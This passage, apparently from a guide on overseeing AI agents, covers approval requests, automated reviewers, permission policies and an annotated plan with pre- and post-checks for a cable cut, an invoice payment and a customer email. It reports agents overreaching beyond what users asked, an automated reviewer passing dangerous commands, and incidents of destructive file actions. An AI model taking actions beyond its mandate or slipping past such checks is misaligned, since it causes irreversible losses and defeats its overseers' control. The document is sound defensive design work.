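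Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated reviewer the default. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so 13.6% may be too pessimistic for a bookkeeper approving a payment. These caveats don't as easily explain why the testers missed most of the same commands as the automated reviewer. It let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only 6 of those, so adding a person after it would have caught about 5% of what it missed.

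In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. Neither figure directly measures how carefully people review, because most individual requests are harmless and a plan offers more to disagree with. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with a few substantial decisions than with many small ones.

Reducing the number of approval requests isn't enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This cut the average number of approval requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group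 blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than people who decided on each action separately.

The rules failed largely because they left most decisions to people. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't isolate the cause, but these results are still a good reason to write "refuse" wherever the company already knows the answer, such as when a payment would be ten times the amount due.

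The wording of a request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found 31 in which the approval request displayed a command without its effect on the user's files. In 80 of the reports, including some of those 31, users had switched on automatic approval. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend making it clearer whether an action is reversible, and warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. For a payment to a changed account, the difference looks like this:

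```
poor:      Allow pay_invoice (118, 2041, 4800)?

better:    Pay $4,800 to supplier 118 for invoice 2041.
           The account number has changed since the last payment.
           Nobody has confirmed the new number by phone.
           Once sent, only the supplier can return the money.
```

### Where a person should approve

The same arithmetic can be used to decide which invoices need approval. Suppose each approval takes $5 of staff time. After the payee check and recalls, the expected loss on the $4,800 payment is $5.04, so an approver would have to catch 99% of the remaining errors to justify the cost. An approver who catches half of them is worthwhile on invoices above about $9,500, while one who catches 13.6% is worthwhile only above about $35,000.

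Routine payments can therefore go through with only the automatic checks. A person should approve or reject the payment if the account is new or has changed, or if the amount is above $10,000. If the amount doesn't match the purchase records, the tool should refuse the payment, and somebody should correct the records or the invoice before the agent tries again.

The emails need one approval, after the first 20 have gone out. An employee receives a copy of one of them, checks it and releases the other 1,180. At $5.50 per run, the review must catch at least 23% of errors to pay for itself. A reviewer who caught only 13.6% would not be worth the cost, so the request should show the date from the production schedule beside the message. The cut needs no approval, because a mistake costs $12 and a sensor can check the result better than a person.

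If nobody answers a request, the action should not go ahead. Metere's design treats an approval request that times out as refused.

### The finished annotation

With these choices filled in, the plan looks like this:

```
1  cut_cable
   class               irreversible, but a long piece can be trimmed
   reversal window     none once the blade is through
   check before        length = length on the order
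                       the reel holds at least 1,220 mm
                       the machine's calibration is valid
   remedy              cut at 1,210 mm, measure, trim
   check after         the sensor reads 1,198.3 to 1,201.7 mm
   if false            too long: trim again
                       too short: cut one replacement, then alert the operator
   if unknown          stop and measure by hand
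   compensate with     nothing; a replacement costs $12
   not checkable       where the blade will cut, until it has cut

2  pay_invoice
   class               irreversible
   reversal window     none once the supplier's bank credits the money
   check before        amount = amount due in the purchase records
                       account = account confirmed with the supplier by phone
                       no payment for this invoice is complete, pending or unknown
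                       balance - pending payments - amount >= 100
   ask a person        if the account is new or changed, or the amount > $10,000
   remedy              the tool runs these checks on the final order, then
                       records the attempt and sends it with key pay-118-2041
   check after         the bank shows one payment of $4,800 to this account
   if false            hold step 3 and alert accounts
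   if unknown          hold step 3 and look up the payment; do not pay again
   compensate with     nothing automatic; accounts ask for a refund
   last tested         2 October, by phoning the bank and supplier contacts
   not checkable       whether the bank will credit the money, until it has;
                       whether the supplier would return an overpayment

3  email_customers
   class               irreversible once a customer's server accepts the message
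   reversal window     only while a message waits in the outbox
   check before        steps 1 and 2 have passed their checks
                       1,200 different addresses, all of affected customers
                       date in every message = date in the production schedule
   remedy              hold all messages, send 20, wait, send the rest
   ask a person        after the first 20
   check after         every address has one acceptance or one bounce
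   if false            stop the remaining messages
   if unknown          wait for the log; do not resend the whole list
   compensate with     a prepared correction to everyone who got the message
   last tested         2 October, on a list of staff addresses
   not checkable       whether customers read and understand the date
```

The agent should not be able to edit any of this, and it doesn't have to carry out the steps itself. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends leaving critical tasks to a fixed script that performs known steps, logs what it changed and writes an "undo file" describing how to restore the earlier state. For these three steps, the log is more useful than the undo file, which can't bring back a payment, an email or a cable.

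After the run, the company can compare the log with the outside world. Metere proposes that an agent's approved actions that are recorded as done should match one to one with the effects others can observe. Here that means one payment at the bank, one message per customer and one finished piece of cable. An extra payment means something bypassed the checks.

### Signs that an annotation is empty

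An annotation can have an entry in every field and still protect nothing. A reviewer should send it back if any of these is true:

- An irreversible step has a postcondition but no earlier check.
- The early check compares the agent's figure with another figure that the agent wrote. Both will contain the same misreading.
- The postcondition would also be true after a disaster. Gemini's check that the original folder was empty had this fault.
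- The check runs before the tool has the final amount, address or text.
- An "unknown" result leads to a retry without a key, or to another tool.
- The reversal window comes from a different route. In the PocketOS case, the 48-hour window applied only to deletions from the dashboard.
- The compensating action has never been tried, or the annotation treats it as automatic when somebody else has to agree to it.
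- Every risky step has the rule "ask a person", and no step has a rule that refuses.
- The approval request displays a command and leaves the person to work out its effect.
- The field for what can't be checked is blank. For a payment or an email, that means nobody has thought about it.
- Nobody has ever seen the check fail. The reviewer can feed the plan a $48,000 invoice in a test system and see which line stops it.
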